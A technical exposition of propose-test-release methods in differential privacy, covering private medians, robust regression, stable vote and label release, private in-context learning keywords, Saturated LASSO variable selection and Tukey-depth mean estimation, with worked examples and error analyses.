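Dwork and Lei's "short-cut" method estimates the regression coefficients θ by finding medians. It divides the records at random into blocks of p, and in each block solves for the coefficients that fit all p records exactly. When p = 2 and one of the explanatory values is a constant, this means drawing a line through two points, so 10,000 records give 5,000 estimates of each coefficient. The method then runs the median algorithm on each coefficient's estimates.

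Many of these lines will be far from the true one, because two points that lie close together can give almost any slope. The median is robust to this as long as the errors in the estimates are as likely to be positive as negative. The method therefore assumes that the errors in y are symmetric around zero and independent of x. Replacing one record affects one block, and so one entry in each list.

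Each coefficient uses 6ε of the privacy budget, so the total is 6pε for p coefficients, or 12ε for two. An office that wants a total of 1 must run every step with ε = 1/12. With 5,000 blocks and Dwork and Lei's threshold, δ is then nearly 1%, about a hundred times 1/n. This office would again have to choose δ first and derive the threshold from it.

### Regression by balancing forces

The second method starts from an established robust estimator, which chooses θ to minimise

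Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ · θ| / ‖xᵢ‖,

where ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of the vector xᵢ. Dwork and Lei chose it partly because its robustness analysis is complicated, which made it a good test of whether robust estimators lead to private ones. In some settings it also uses the data more efficiently than the short-cut method.

With two coefficients, the pairs (θ₁, θ₂) that fit a record exactly form a line in the plane. The record's term in the sum is the distance from θ to that line, so the estimator finds the point with the smallest total distance to the n lines.

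Each line acts like a force of 1 pulling θ towards it. Dividing by ‖xᵢ‖ makes the force the same for every record, so an extreme record pulls no harder than any other. The forces balance at the solution. At any other point there is a net force, and adding or deleting one record changes it by at most 1. The number of additions and deletions needed to make that point a solution is the length of the net force, rounded up. If several lines pass through the point, their forces can take a range of values, and one uses the smallest possible net force.

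The private algorithm uses this to measure stability:

1. Fit the small blocks as in the short-cut method, and run the spread algorithm on the estimates of each coefficient. This gives spreads s₁ and s₂.
2. Divide the plane into rectangular cells with sides s₁/n^(1/4) and s₂/n^(1/4), and find the cell that contains the solution.
3. Find the smallest number of additions and deletions that would put a solution outside the cell.
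4. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to this number and compare the result with ln²n + 2. If it is higher, release both coefficients, each with Laplace noise proportional to the matching side of the cell.
5. If the test fails, try again with cells shifted by half in one direction, in the other, and in both.

The n lines cut the plane into about n² pieces, and the net force is constant within each piece, so Step 3 can check one point per piece outside the cell instead of infinitely many. Each check takes about n operations, so the search takes time of order n³. The same reasoning gives the running time of n^(p+1) for p coefficients.

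Dwork and Lei put the privacy cost at (2^p + 3p + 1)ε, or 11ε when p = 2. The term 2^p comes from the shifted grids, because each coefficient's bins can be shifted or not:

| Coefficients | Short-cut method | Robust method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12ε | 11ε |
| 3 | 18ε | 18ε |
| 5 | 30ε | 48ε |
| 10 | 60ε | 1,055ε |

The theorem's figure of 11ε is too low for neighbours that differ by a replacement. Replacing a record is one deletion and one addition, so it can change the count in step 3 by 2, and each test then has a privacy loss of 2ε instead of ε. The release also has a privacy loss of 2ε, because both coefficients can move by the full side of a cell and the noise added to each is suited to only one such move. The method is still private, but the total with four tests is 16ε.

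For accuracy, the second method needs the same assumptions about the errors in y, and the errors of the block estimates must have a continuous, positive density. The average of the function the method minimises must also be smooth and have a clear minimum at the true coefficients. Under these conditions, the probability of ⊥ becomes negligible as n grows, and the estimates converge to the true coefficients.

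### A general definition

The median algorithm calls the spread algorithm, and the regressions call one or both of them several times. Dwork and Lei first proved privacy for each algorithm separately. They noticed that the proofs repeated the same steps, which led them to the general definition outlined earlier. The full definition allows one algorithm's output to be another's input.

Let T(D, s) be a randomised algorithm whose inputs are a dataset D and a value s, from which it works out its proposal. The value s may be ⊥. T is an (ε, δ)-PTR function if it meets four conditions:

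1. If s = ⊥, then T returns ⊥.
2. For any other s and any neighbouring D and D′, the probability of ⊥ on D is at most e^ε times the probability on D′. The same is true of the probability of an answer.
3. For each dataset D there is a set G(D) of good inputs. If s is in G(D), then for every neighbour D′ and every set C of answers, Pr[T(D, s) ∈ C] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[T(D′, s) ∈ C].
4. If s is not in G(D), then T gives an answer on D with probability at most δ.

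For the median, s is the estimated spread, and G(D) contains the spreads for which at least two records must change to move the median out of its bin. For any fixed s, T is (2ε, δ)-differentially private under the conditions. The proof uses the same two cases as the basic proof.

Under the first condition, if one algorithm cannot find a suitable scale, the algorithms that depend on it return ⊥ without accessing the data, so they cause no further privacy loss.

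### The cascade rule

In a cascade, which retries until a test passes, a failed attempt costs only ε because it stops before the release step. A cascade of J attempts therefore costs (J + 1)ε. Cascades can also have several levels, where the answer from one level is the input s for the next. If there are K levels, and level k makes up to J_k attempts, adding up the levels gives a total cost of

(K + ΣJ_k)ε and (ΣJ_k)δ.

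The spread algorithm has one level with two attempts and a privacy parameter of 3ε. The median algorithm has two such levels and a privacy parameter of 6ε, while basic composition would give 8ε. The privacy parameters of separate cascades, as in the short-cut regression, add up.

These totals assume the worst case, in which the algorithm uses every attempt. *Privacy accounting εconomics* shows that an office can instead assign a separate amount to each kind of output, here ε for ⊥ and 2ε for a number, and deduct from its budget only the amount for the output that occurs. If the spread and the median both succeed at the first attempt, the office has used 4ε and can use the other 2ε for further queries.

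It cannot treat δ in the same way. An earlier version of the theorem also let the deduction from δ depend on the output. That version was false, but neither its authors nor its reviewers noticed. The authors found the error when they checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

### Removing the bins

Dwork and Lei proved that their estimates converge, but not how large the error is for a given number of records. Avella-Medina and Brunel (2020), in *Propose, Test, Release*, gave error bounds that hold with high probability, and changed the algorithm in several ways to get them:

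- They count changes without using bins. Their score is the smallest number of records that must change to move the estimate by more than β.
- They set β from assumptions about the distribution, so there is no separate step to estimate the spread.
- They use Gaussian noise in both the test and the release, with standard deviations √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε and β√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. The threshold is 1 + 2 ln(1.25/δ)/ε, and they state the guarantee as (2ε, 2e^ε·δ + δ²).

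Their score has a flaw. It measures from the dataset's own median, and this starting point moves when a record changes. Take β = 1 and 1,000 values, and let the median be the 500th in order:

| Dataset | Median | Changes needed to move the median by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 zeros, one 1, 499 values of 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 499 zeros, one 1, 500 values of 1.5 | 1 | 500 |

The datasets are neighbours, but for ordinary privacy parameters the algorithm almost never answers on the first and almost always does on the second, so whether it answers reveals one person's record. The same definition appears in *Differentially private sub-Gaussian location estimators* (2019) and in *Differentially private depth functions and their associated medians* (2021), which extends the method to data with many dimensions.

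Avella-Medina and Brunel use a different formula when they explain how to compute the score for a median, and adopting it is a simple repair. The formula finds the first k at which LSₖ(x) exceeds β. This is the ordinary stability score, which changes by at most one between neighbours. An office that uses it gets the privacy guarantee, and the error bounds below need only slightly different constants.

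### Error bounds for the median

Avella-Medina and Brunel assume that the density is at least L everywhere within a distance r of the true median. The data can be unbounded, and the distribution does not need to have a mean. For a large enough n, the error is then at most

√(ln(2/τ)/(2nL²)) + O(1/(ε²n))

with probability at least 1 − 2τ. The first term is the bound for the ordinary sample median. The second is the cost of privacy, and it becomes relatively unimportant as n grows.

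The constants hidden in the second term are large. For the 10,000 incomes, take L = 0.016 per $1,000, r = $10,000, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 1%. Their formula sets β at about $1,200. The first term is then about $1,000 and the second about $21,000. The two terms become equal only at around 4 million records.

Much of this comes from the choice of noise. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the Gaussian noise has standard deviation 5.3β/ε, while the Laplace noise has scale β/ε. Gaussian noise exceeds 13.7β/ε in absolute value 1% of the time, compared with 4.6β/ε for Laplace noise. Avella-Medina and Brunel consider the Gaussian version always preferable, because its tails are lighter and both versions need a positive δ, but the lighter tails help only for errors with probability below about 10⁻²³. The Laplace version also has a lower threshold, which allows a smaller β. In the income example, the Laplace version would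 reduce the privacy term from $21,000 to about $2,500.

The office no longer needs to know the range of the median, but it does need L and r, which amounts to knowing the spread near the median. For normally distributed data with a known standard deviation, both follow from theory. Dwork and Lei's algorithm estimates the spread instead, which adds 4ε to the privacy loss and makes the result less precise.

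### Error bounds for the mean

When the data are unbounded, propose-test-release cannot be applied directly to the mean. Changing one record can move the mean any distance, so every dataset is unsafe for every β. Avella-Medina and Brunel instead use the median of means. They divide the data into K blocks, average each block, and apply their median algorithm to the K averages. The averages have a more symmetric distribution than the original data, so its median is close to the true mean.

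They assume that the third moment is finite, which allows heavy tails but rules out the most extreme ones. The error from privacy then falls as 1/√n, as fast as the ordinary sampling error, so it never becomes negligible in comparison. If the data also have a density, the result improves. With about n^(1/3) blocks of n^(2/3) records each, the error is at most a constant times

σ√(ln(4/τ)/n)

plus a term of order 1/(ε²n^(2/3)), where σ is the standard deviation. This number of blocks balances two effects. More blocks pack the averages more densely around their median and so permit a smaller β, but each average then covers fewer records and is less symmetric. To set β, the office must know σ and a bound on the third moment.

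### What an algorithm with δ = 0 can achieve

Later in 2020, Tzamos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zadik (2020), in *Optimal Private Median Estimation under Minimal Distributional Assumptions*, found the best possible accuracy for the median under pure differential privacy. They make the same assumption about L and r, and also require the median to lie in a known range from −R to R. To get within α of it with probability at least 1 − τ, an algorithm needs a number of records of order

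ln(1/τ)/(L²α²) + ln(1/τ)/(εLα) + ln(R/α + 1)/(εLr).

The middle term corresponds to an error of order 1/(εn), an improvement on the 1/(ε²n) of Avella-Medina and Brunel.

Tzamos and colleagues' algorithm always gives an answer, without testing the data first. They start with a mechanism that is private only among typical datasets, those with many values around the median. A general theorem then extends it to all other datasets. The extension doubles ε but doesn't change the mechanism's behaviour on typical datasets. Such extensions are often too slow to compute, but they found a polynomial-time method for the median.

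The last term arises because the median's location is unknown. It grows slowly with R. When α = 1, raising R from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles it. But the lower bound shows that no purely private algorithm can avoid this term, so without a known range, no number of records is enough for such an algorithm. Propose-test-release doesn't need a known range because it allows a positive δ.

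## Releasing votes and selected variables without noise

An office can't add noise to a diagnosis or a list of variables, but it can publish either one exactly if the distance to instability is large enough. Such answers are often stable. For example, replacing one record in a regression almost always shifts the fitted coefficients a little, but it may well leave the same ones at zero.

The exponential mechanism can also choose from a list of candidates, but it needs the best one to have a larger lead when the list is longer. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 variables from 1,000. Suppose each set has a score that one record can change by at most 1, and all the other sets trail the best one by the same amount. With ε = 1, the exponential mechanism needs a lead of about 69 to pick the best set 99% of the time. Propose-test-release with δ = 10⁻⁶ needs a lead of 38, however many sets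 there are. Replacing one record shrinks the lead by at most 2, so a lead of 38 guarantees a distance of at least 18, which is enough for a 99% chance of release.

Smith and Thakurta (2013) show in *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments* that no private algorithm can do much better. If a private algorithm gives different answers on two datasets, each with at least some constant probability, the datasets must be at least a constant times ln(1/δ)/ε records apart, which is the same order as the noisy test's threshold.

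### Testing agreement across random subsamples

Smith and Thakurta's basic algorithm applies the noisy test to the distance to instability. But computing that distance can require a search through all nearby datasets, and the selection procedure may be unstable even on ordinary data. Smith and Thakurta solve both problems by running the procedure on many random subsamples and releasing the most common answer. The gap between the top two counts then gives a stability score without any search.

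They call a procedure f *q-subsampling stable* on a dataset if f gives the same answer on a random subsample as on the full data at least three quarters of the time, where the subsample includes each record with probability q. The algorithm works as follows, with a small correction in step 4:

1. Set q = ε/(32 ln(1/δ)) and m = ln(n/δ)/q².
2. Draw m subsamples, including each record in each one with probability q. If any record appears in more than 2mq subsamples, which is twice the expected number, start the draw again.
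3. Run f on every subsample and count how often each answer occurs.
4. Divide the gap between the two highest counts by 4mq and subtract 1. The result is the score, or 0 if it is negative.
5. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the score. If the result exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε, release the most common answer. Otherwise return ⊥.

A record appears in at most 2mq subsamples. Replacing it can switch each of those subsamples' votes from the leading answer to the runner-up, and each switch moves the gap by 2, so one replacement moves the gap by at most 4mq and the score by at most 1. Subtracting 1 ensures that a positive score rules out a change of winner after one replacement. Smith and Thakurta omit this subtraction. They divide by 4mq in their proof but by 2mq in their algorithm listing, and dividing by 2mq would let one record move the score by 2. They define neighbours by adding or removing a record,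 but the argument also works for replacements, because the new record takes the old one's place in the same subsamples.

If f is q-subsampling stable, the algorithm provably releases the right answer with probability at least 1 − 3δ, regardless of how many answers are possible. However, it needs more data than the non-private procedure. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, q is about 1/442, so if a procedure usually finds the right model from 100 records, its private version needs about 44,200. Earlier methods of this kind needed roughly the square of the original number of records.

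The office would also have to run f about 4.8 million times. If the records are independent draws from one population, it can do far less computation by splitting them once into separate blocks. Each record then affects only one vote, and a gap of 38 is enough. For example, 12,000 records make 120 blocks of 100, which require 120 runs of f. If each block gives the right answer with probability 3/4, the gap reaches 38 about 99% of the time.

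### Labels from separately trained models

Bassily and colleagues use separate blocks of private data to label public data. For example, a hospital might have private patient records with diagnoses and a public collection of similar cases without them. It splits its private records into k blocks and trains one model on each. The models then vote on a diagnosis for each public case, and the hospital releases the winner if the vote is stable enough. The privacy proof concerns only the votes, so the models can be of any kind, including neural networks.

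The hospital can then train a new model on the public cases and their released labels. This is post-processing, so the hospital can publish the new model and let people use it without limit.

But the hospital may need thousands of labels, and under basic composition, 1,000 separate tests would lead to 1,000 times the privacy loss of one. Bassily and colleagues avoid most of this loss with the sparse vector technique. The hospital sets a limit T on failed tests and adds noise to both the threshold and each score. It keeps the same noisy threshold until a test fails, then draws a new one. It stops once more than T tests have failed.

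Passing a test adds almost no privacy loss because the labels share a noisy threshold. Suppose that on a neighbouring dataset every score is 1 lower. If the noisy threshold were also 1 lower, the same labels would pass. The noise in the threshold hides this single shift, however many labels pass. A failed test requires a further shift in that vote's own noise, so the privacy loss grows with the number of failures.

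The whole procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Its accuracy guarantee covers m public cases, of which at most T are difficult. For each of the others, a model trained on one chunk must give one particular label with probability at least 3/4. The hospital then releases that label for all of them with probability at least 1 − τ, provided that the number of chunks is

k = 136 · ln(4mT/min(δ, τ/2)) · √(T ln(2/δ))/ε.

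For 1,000 cases with T = 50, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 5%, this is about 95,000 chunks. For a million cases with the same settings, it is about 121,000, so the number of labels has little effect. Few hospitals have enough patients for even 95,000 chunks. The constant 136 comes from a worst-case proof, so fewer chunks might be enough in practice. However, the vote gap must be halved for one record to change the score by at most 1, which would roughly double the number of chunks required.

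In practice T also has to grow with m. Bassily and colleagues show that if each model mislabels at most B of the m cases, then fewer than 3B cases can have more than a third of the votes wrong. If the models are wrong 2% of the time, the hospital should allow for unstable votes on up to 6% of cases. The number of chunks needed then grows in proportion to √(0.06m), ignoring logarithmic factors. With advanced composition, a tighter way of adding up privacy losses than basic composition, it would grow in proportion to √m. The technique reduces the number of chunks needed by a factor of about four at this error rate, and by more if the models are more accurate.

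The new model's data requirement depends on the VC dimension V, which measures how complex a pattern a class of models can fit. If some model in the class is always right, reaching an error rate of α takes about (V/α)^(3/2) private records, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is √(V/α) times the number needed without privacy, or about 32 times for V = 10 and α = 1%. Bassily and colleagues also use Dwork and Lei's shifted bins to handle predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. Only predictions that do not cluster near 0 or 1 then count towards the limit T.

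### Keywords from a language model

The same idea works for sets of words. A language model often answers better when its prompt includes a few worked examples, which is called in-context learning. But if the examples come from private records, the answer may repeat them. Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, divide the private examples into separate groups and ask the model the same question once with each group. They count how many answers contain each word, because whole answers rarely match word for word and a vote on them would fail. They then release the K most common words and ask the model to write a new answer from them.

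Changing one private example can change every word of one answer, but it changes each word's count by at most 1. The gap between the Kth and (K+1)th counts therefore moves by at most 2. If the gap is larger than 2, one change cannot alter the set of top words. The office must still test the gap with noise, as it would for a vote. With the Laplace test, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a 99% chance of release requires a gap of about 38. For that chance, if the Kth word appears in 60 of 100 answers, the next word can appear in at most 22.

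Wu and colleagues tried this on questions about documents, using the model OpenLLaMA-13B, and on summaries of dialogues, using GPT-3 Davinci. Their main measure was ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in words with a reference answer, out of 100:

| Method | Document questions | Dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No private examples | 19.1 | 35.3 |
| Average of the answers' embeddings, ε = 1 | 37.8 | 38.2 |
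| Keywords by propose-test-release, ε = 1 | 59.9 | 38.5 |
| Keywords by joint exponential mechanism, ε = 1 | not tested | 40.0 |
| Keywords without noise | 62.4 | 41.0 (42.4 with ranking) |
| Ordinary prompt with private examples | 50.7 | 43.3 |

On document questions, the private keywords did better than an ordinary prompt without privacy protection. Wu and colleagues attribute this to agreement among many answers, which is more reliable than a single answer.

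The joint exponential mechanism did better than propose-test-release on summaries. It draws the whole list of K words at once and releases their order, which helps the model write the summary. But it needs a limited vocabulary, so Wu and colleagues did not use it for document questions, where the possible words may be unlimited. Propose-test-release works without a limited vocabulary, though its test occasionally fails.

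### The most strongly related pairs

With keywords, the office decides in advance how many to release. Bastian, Dette and Dunsche (2025), in *Differentially Private Testing for Relevant Dependencies in High Dimensions*, let the data determine the size of the set. They test whether any two of many variables are related more strongly than a chosen threshold, for instance whether any two genetic variants tend to occur together. The test has much more power if they can focus it on the most strongly related pairs.

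Bastian and colleagues measure each pair with Kendall's τ, a correlation based on ranks, and sort the pairs by its absolute value. They use a noisy maximum to pick the position of the largest gap between successive values. This choice is differentially private, so the office can treat the position as fixed and test whether the gap there is stable. Replacing one of n records moves each τ by at most 4/n and the gap by at most 8/n. If a noisy lower estimate of the gap exceeds 8/n, the office releases the set of pairs above the gap, or a random selection of them if there are many. Otherwise, it uses a more conservative test that does not need the set.

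They applied the method to 2,000 people and 750 variants from a short stretch of chromosome 22, which gives 280,875 pairs. Here 8/n is 0.004, but the allowance for noise means a gap must be about 0.027 to have an even chance of passing. The test succeeded and released a single pair. The method then gave evidence of a correlation above 0.63, while a simpler private test based on a general probability bound reached only 0.47. However, the privacy guarantee was weak because δ was 1/n.

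A second example used protein measurements from 324 men with and without prostate cancer. No gap was large enough to release a set, but the fallback still showed a difference between the groups. It gave evidence of correlations above 0.38 among the cancer patients but only above 0.11 among the healthy men. An office can therefore decline to release a set and still answer the question it wanted the set for.

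### Selecting variables with the LASSO

The LASSO is a standard method for finding the few variables that matter among many candidates. It chooses regression coefficients θ to minimise

(1/2n) · Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ · θ)² + λ · Σ |θⱼ|.

The first term measures how badly the model fits, and the second penalises large coefficients. With a high enough penalty λ, many coefficients are exactly zero, and the selected variables are those with nonzero coefficients.

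An office could run the LASSO on separate blocks and combine the results by vote, but small blocks often select different variables. *Feature Selection from Differentially Private Correlations* (Swope, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) examined a 2012 method of this kind that splits n records into √n blocks. In a simulation with 100 records, 100 variables and no privacy noise, this method found the five true variables much less often than a simple ranking by correlation with the outcome. A private version of the ranking also matched or beat the block method on 19 real datasets. Those datasets, with 31 to 248 records each, are far too small for a stability test on subsamples. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Smith and Thakurta's subsamples of the largest one would average about half a record.

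Smith and Thakurta therefore also developed a test that uses a single LASSO fit to all the data. It checks four quantities: how close an unselected variable is to entering the model, how distinct the selected variables are from one another, and the sizes of the smallest and largest nonzero coefficients. Each quantity has a threshold and a limit on how much one record can change it. Together, these give a lower bound on the distance to instability.

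Smith and Thakurta prove that this test needs no more records than the ordinary LASSO, up to a constant factor, if the number of candidates p is large enough. Ignoring constants, the condition is ln p > s^(3/2) · ln(1/δ)/ε, where s is the number of true variables. For s = 2, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, p must exceed about 10¹⁷. *Better Private Linear Regression Through* (2023) points out a more immediate obstacle: the user must supply detailed information about the best LASSO model before running the test.

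### The score behind Saturated LASSO

Gu and Cai built on the 2013 test to create Saturated LASSO, which combines a sharper score with their Saturated release rule. The score starts from two margins:

- The **active margin** is the size of the smallest nonzero coefficient. If it shrinks to zero, a selected variable drops out.
- The **inactive margin** concerns the unselected variables. A variable stays out of the model as long as its average product with the model's errors is below λ in absolute value. The margin is λ minus the largest such product.

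The selected set cannot change while both margins are positive. The algorithm divides each margin by a bound on how far one replacement can move it, which gives the number of replacements the margin can withstand.

These bounds hold only while the fit is well behaved, so the office sets three public limits. P limits the total size of the coefficients. C limits how strongly any unselected variable is related to the selected ones. I limits how sensitive the coefficients are to small changes in the data, a sensitivity that is high when selected variables nearly duplicate each other. The distances to these limits, suitably scaled, give three more ratios. The score is the smallest of the five ratios, rounded up, minus 1.

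For example, suppose an office has 10,000 records and clips every variable to lie between −1 and 1. One replacement can then change the average product of any two variables by at most 2/n = 0.0002. With P = 1, C = 1 and I = 4, the bounds are:

- active margin: I · (0.0002 + 0.0002 · P) = 0.0016
- inactive margin: 0.0002 + 0.0002 · P + C · 0.0016 = 0.0020

If the smallest nonzero coefficient is 0.08 and the inactive margin is 0.041, the active margin can withstand 50 replacements and the inactive margin 20.5. If the other three ratios are larger, the score is 21 − 1 = 20. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the Saturated rule then releases the set with probability 99.97%. With 5,000 records and the same margins, one replacement could move everything twice as far, so the score would be 10 and the probability of release only 3.5%.

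This score is sharper than the 2013 version because the older test requires the products for unselected variables to stay below λ/2 instead of λ. The older test also uses a looser bound on how far the coefficients can move, and that bound gets worse as the number of selected variables grows.

The difference affects how strong a true effect must be. Gu and Cai prove that Saturated LASSO finds exactly the right variables, with high probability, if every true coefficient is at least a constant times

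√(ln d/n) + √(ln n) · ln(ε/δ)/(nε),

where d is the number of candidates. The first term applies even without privacy. The second is the cost of privacy, and it does not depend on how many variables matter, whereas the corresponding term for the 2013 method grows as s^(3/2). The theorem also assumes that the variables are not too strongly correlated and that n is at least of order s² ln d, so a longer list of true variables still requires more data.

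For moderately small δ, no private method can improve on the second term by more than a factor of √(ln n). In this range, the hardest task is to distinguish the true set from one with a single variable swapped. When δ is extremely small or zero, sets that differ in many variables also become hard to distinguish, and the signal needed grows with s.

### How often it finds the right variables

Gu and Cai compared Saturated LASSO with the 2013 test, which they adapted to replacement neighbours, and with noisy iterative hard thresholding. The latter estimates the coefficients in small steps, adding noise and keeping only the largest ones at each step. With 3,000 records, 3,000 candidates, three true variables with coefficients of 0.5, and ε = 4, the results over 500 runs were:

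| Method | Right set released | Wrong set released | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated LASSO | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2013 stability test | 3.6% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Noisy iterative hard thresholding | 48.8% | 51.2% | 0% |

The 2013 method had selected the right variables in every run, so it failed only by abstaining. Noisy thresholding always gives an answer, but here the answer was wrong about half the time. It caught up with Saturated LASSO at 10,000 records.

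These privacy settings were lenient. An ε of 4 lets one record change a probability by a factor of 55, and δ was about 0.0015, or 4.5/n. At these values, even with a score of 2, the Saturated rule releases the set 98% of the time, and the standard Laplace test would release it about 90% of the time. Most of the gap between the two LASSO methods therefore probably comes from the scores rather than the release rules.

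In another simulation, with five true coefficients of 0.3 and a stricter ε of 0.5, Saturated LASSO recovered the right set in 4.6% of runs with 1,000 records and 93.2% with 3,000. With ε = 1.5, recovery was nearly perfect with 2,000 or more records. The LASSO itself again selected the right set in every run.

### A test on census data

Real variables are often harder to work with than simulated ones, so Gu and Cai also used housing records from the 2023 American Community Survey. The records cover 140,143 occupied homes in California and provide 54 candidate variables. Gu and Cai still simulated the outcomes so that they would know the right answer. They made the outcomes depend on the number of rooms, the size of the household, whether the main heating was electric, and whether the home dated from before 1940.

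The private method, run with δ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, needed more records than the ordinary LASSO to find the right four variables, especially when ε was small. The ordinary LASSO found them in 40% of runs with 1,000 homes and in every run with 8,000 or more. With ε = 2, the private method succeeded in 54.4% of runs with 16,000 homes and 98% with 24,000. With 32,000 homes, it succeeded in 69.2% of runs at ε = 1 and in every run at ε = 2.

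None of the runs in this comparison released a wrong set, but the test does not guarantee this. The score measures whether the selected set would stay the same if the data changed, and a wrong set can also be stable, for instance if the survey left out an important variable.

The office must also choose the penalty λ, the clipping limits and the constants P, C and I without looking at the private data. The constants are the easiest to choose because they affect only the score. The office can try many combinations from a public list and use the highest score. It cannot do this with λ, because a different penalty can select different variables.

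Gu and Cai suggest setting λ from public information or a small non-sensitive sample, because choosing it from the private data would use part of the privacy budget. In the main simulations, they tuned the methods on separate synthetic samples from the same kind of model, but an office with real data may not have such samples. In the census study, with 32,000 homes and ε = 1, private recovery varied markedly across the values of λ they tried, while the ordinary LASSO did equally well with all of them.

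## Estimating means and regressions in many dimensions

After choosing its variables, an office may want to publish an average or a regression coefficient for each one. Adding noise to many numbers at once raises a new problem, because the right amount of noise differs by direction.

Suppose a clinic measures each patient's blood pressure in both arms and wants to publish the average for each arm. Patients differ a lot from one another, so the mean of a patient's two readings has a standard deviation of 15. But each patient's two readings are usually close, and their difference has a standard deviation of 3. A plot of the readings, with one arm on each axis, is a long, thin cloud. If the clinic adds equal noise in every direction, it must add enough to hide a patient at the far end of the cloud, and that noise can be much larger than the average difference between the arms.

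The Mahalanobis distance measures error in a way that takes account of this. For an estimate m and a true mean μ, it is the largest value, over all directions v, of

v · (m − μ) / (standard deviation of the data in direction v).

An error of 3 in the overall level of blood pressure is a Mahalanobis error of 0.2, while the same error in the difference between the arms is a Mahalanobis error of 1. Without privacy, the sample mean of d variables reaches a Mahalanobis error of α with about d/α² records, whatever the covariance of the data.

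One remedy would be to estimate the shape privately first, and then fit the noise to it. The shape is given by the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each variable and the extent to which each pair varies together. Unfortunately, this matrix has about d²/2 separate entries, and known private methods need at least d^(3/2) records to estimate it well enough. Brown and colleagues compared the costs in 2021. Here κ is the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest, which is 100 for the clinic. The last column takes d = 10,000, α = 0.5, ε = 1 and κ = 100, and ignores constants and most logarithmic factors:

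| Method | Order of records needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | d/α² | 40,000 |
| Equal noise in every direction | d/α² + d√κ/(αε) | 240,000 |
| Rough private covariance first, with κ known | d/α² + d/(αε) + d^(3/2)·√(ln κ)/ε | 2.2 million |
| Full private covariance, with nothing known | d²/α² + d²/(αε) | 600 million |
| Brown and colleagues' sampler | d/α² + d/(αε) + ln(1/δ)/ε | 60,000 |

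The sampler does not estimate the covariance. It draws a random point from the middle of the data, and the shape of the data limits how far the point can stray in each direction. The test therefore checks whether the whole sampling procedure is private on the data at hand, rather than whether a single number has low sensitivity, as it does for a median.

### Tukey depth

To draw a point from the middle, the sampler needs a measure of how central a point is. With two variables, a line through the point divides the records into two sides, and records on the line count toward both. The point's Tukey depth is the smallest count on either side across all such lines. With more variables, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents replace lines. With one variable, the depth is the smaller of the number of values at or below the point and the number at or above it, so the median is the deepest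 point.

Amin, Joseph and colleagues (2022), in *Easy Differentially Private Linear Regression*, illustrate depth with six records at (1, 1), (3, 3), (5, 5), (5, 7), (6, 3) and (7, 3):

- The point (5, 4) has depth 2, because every line through it has at least two records on each side.
- The point (2, 2) has depth 1, because a line through it can cut off (1, 1) alone.
- The point (3, 5) has depth 0. It lies outside the triangle that encloses the records, so a line through it can leave all six on one side.

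Replacing one record changes the depth of any point by at most 1. Stretching, rotating or skewing the data doesn't change any point's depth, so depth doesn't depend on the units or on correlations. In a large sample from a normal distribution, the points with depth of at least n/4 form an ellipsoid that reaches about 0.67 standard deviations from the mean in every direction. For the clinic's data, this is a long, thin ellipse, like the cloud of points.

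### Sampling only from deep points

Changing one record changes a point's depth by at most 1, so the exponential mechanism could use depth as its score and draw a point y with probability density proportional to e^(ε·depth(y)/2), if such a distribution existed. It doesn't, because the points of depth 0 extend to infinity in every direction and their total weight is infinite. An office could restrict the draw to a fixed box, but it would need to know in advance where the data lie.

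Brown and colleagues restrict the draw to points of depth at least n/4. This restricted exponential mechanism needs no box, but the data now determine the region, which can make the mechanism unsafe. Suppose 76 of 100 people have incomes between 40 and 60, and the other 24 have incomes of a billion. Points above 60 have depth at most 24, so the sampler never picks one. If one of the 76 incomes changes to a billion, every point between 60 and a billion has depth 25 and enters the region. Each has a much lower weight than the median, but there are so many that, with ε = 1, the sampler picks one of them over 99.9% of the time.

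The mechanism first runs the usual noisy test, counting a dataset as unsafe if changing one record can shift the sampler's distribution too much. If the test passes, it draws a point from the restricted exponential mechanism and publishes that point without the region it came from.

### Why ordinary data pass

The definition of an unsafe dataset doesn't give a practical way to measure the distance to one. Brown and colleagues found a sufficient condition that uses only volumes. Let V_j be the volume of the region with depth of at least j, and let t = n/4. If some g > 0 satisfies

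(V_(t−k−1) / V_(t+k+g+1)) · e^(−εg/2) ≤ δ/(4e^ε),

then more than k records must change to reach an unsafe dataset.

The condition works because changing one record threatens privacy only at the edge of the region, where points enter or leave. After k changes, the larger region in the numerator still contains every point near the edge. Every point in the smaller region in the denominator is still at least g deeper than the edge, so it has at least e^(εg/2) times the weight of a point there. If the larger region isn't too much bigger than the smaller one, the draw is very unlikely to land at the edge.

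For example, suppose there are 500 records of 10 normally distributed variables, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and the depth regions exactly match those of the population. With k = 18 and g = 62, the outer region reaches 3.6 times as far as the inner one, so its volume is about 360,000 times as large. The factor e^(−31) more than offsets this increase, so the condition holds. The distance is then large enough to give a 99% chance of passing the test. Real samples deviate from the population, so the office would need more records.

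The volume ratio grows exponentially with d, but the factor e^(−εg/2) shrinks exponentially with n, since g can be a fixed fraction of n. A number of records proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε is therefore enough to pass the test. Because ln(1/δ) is added to d rather than multiplied by it, the office can choose a very small δ with few extra records, even when there are many variables.

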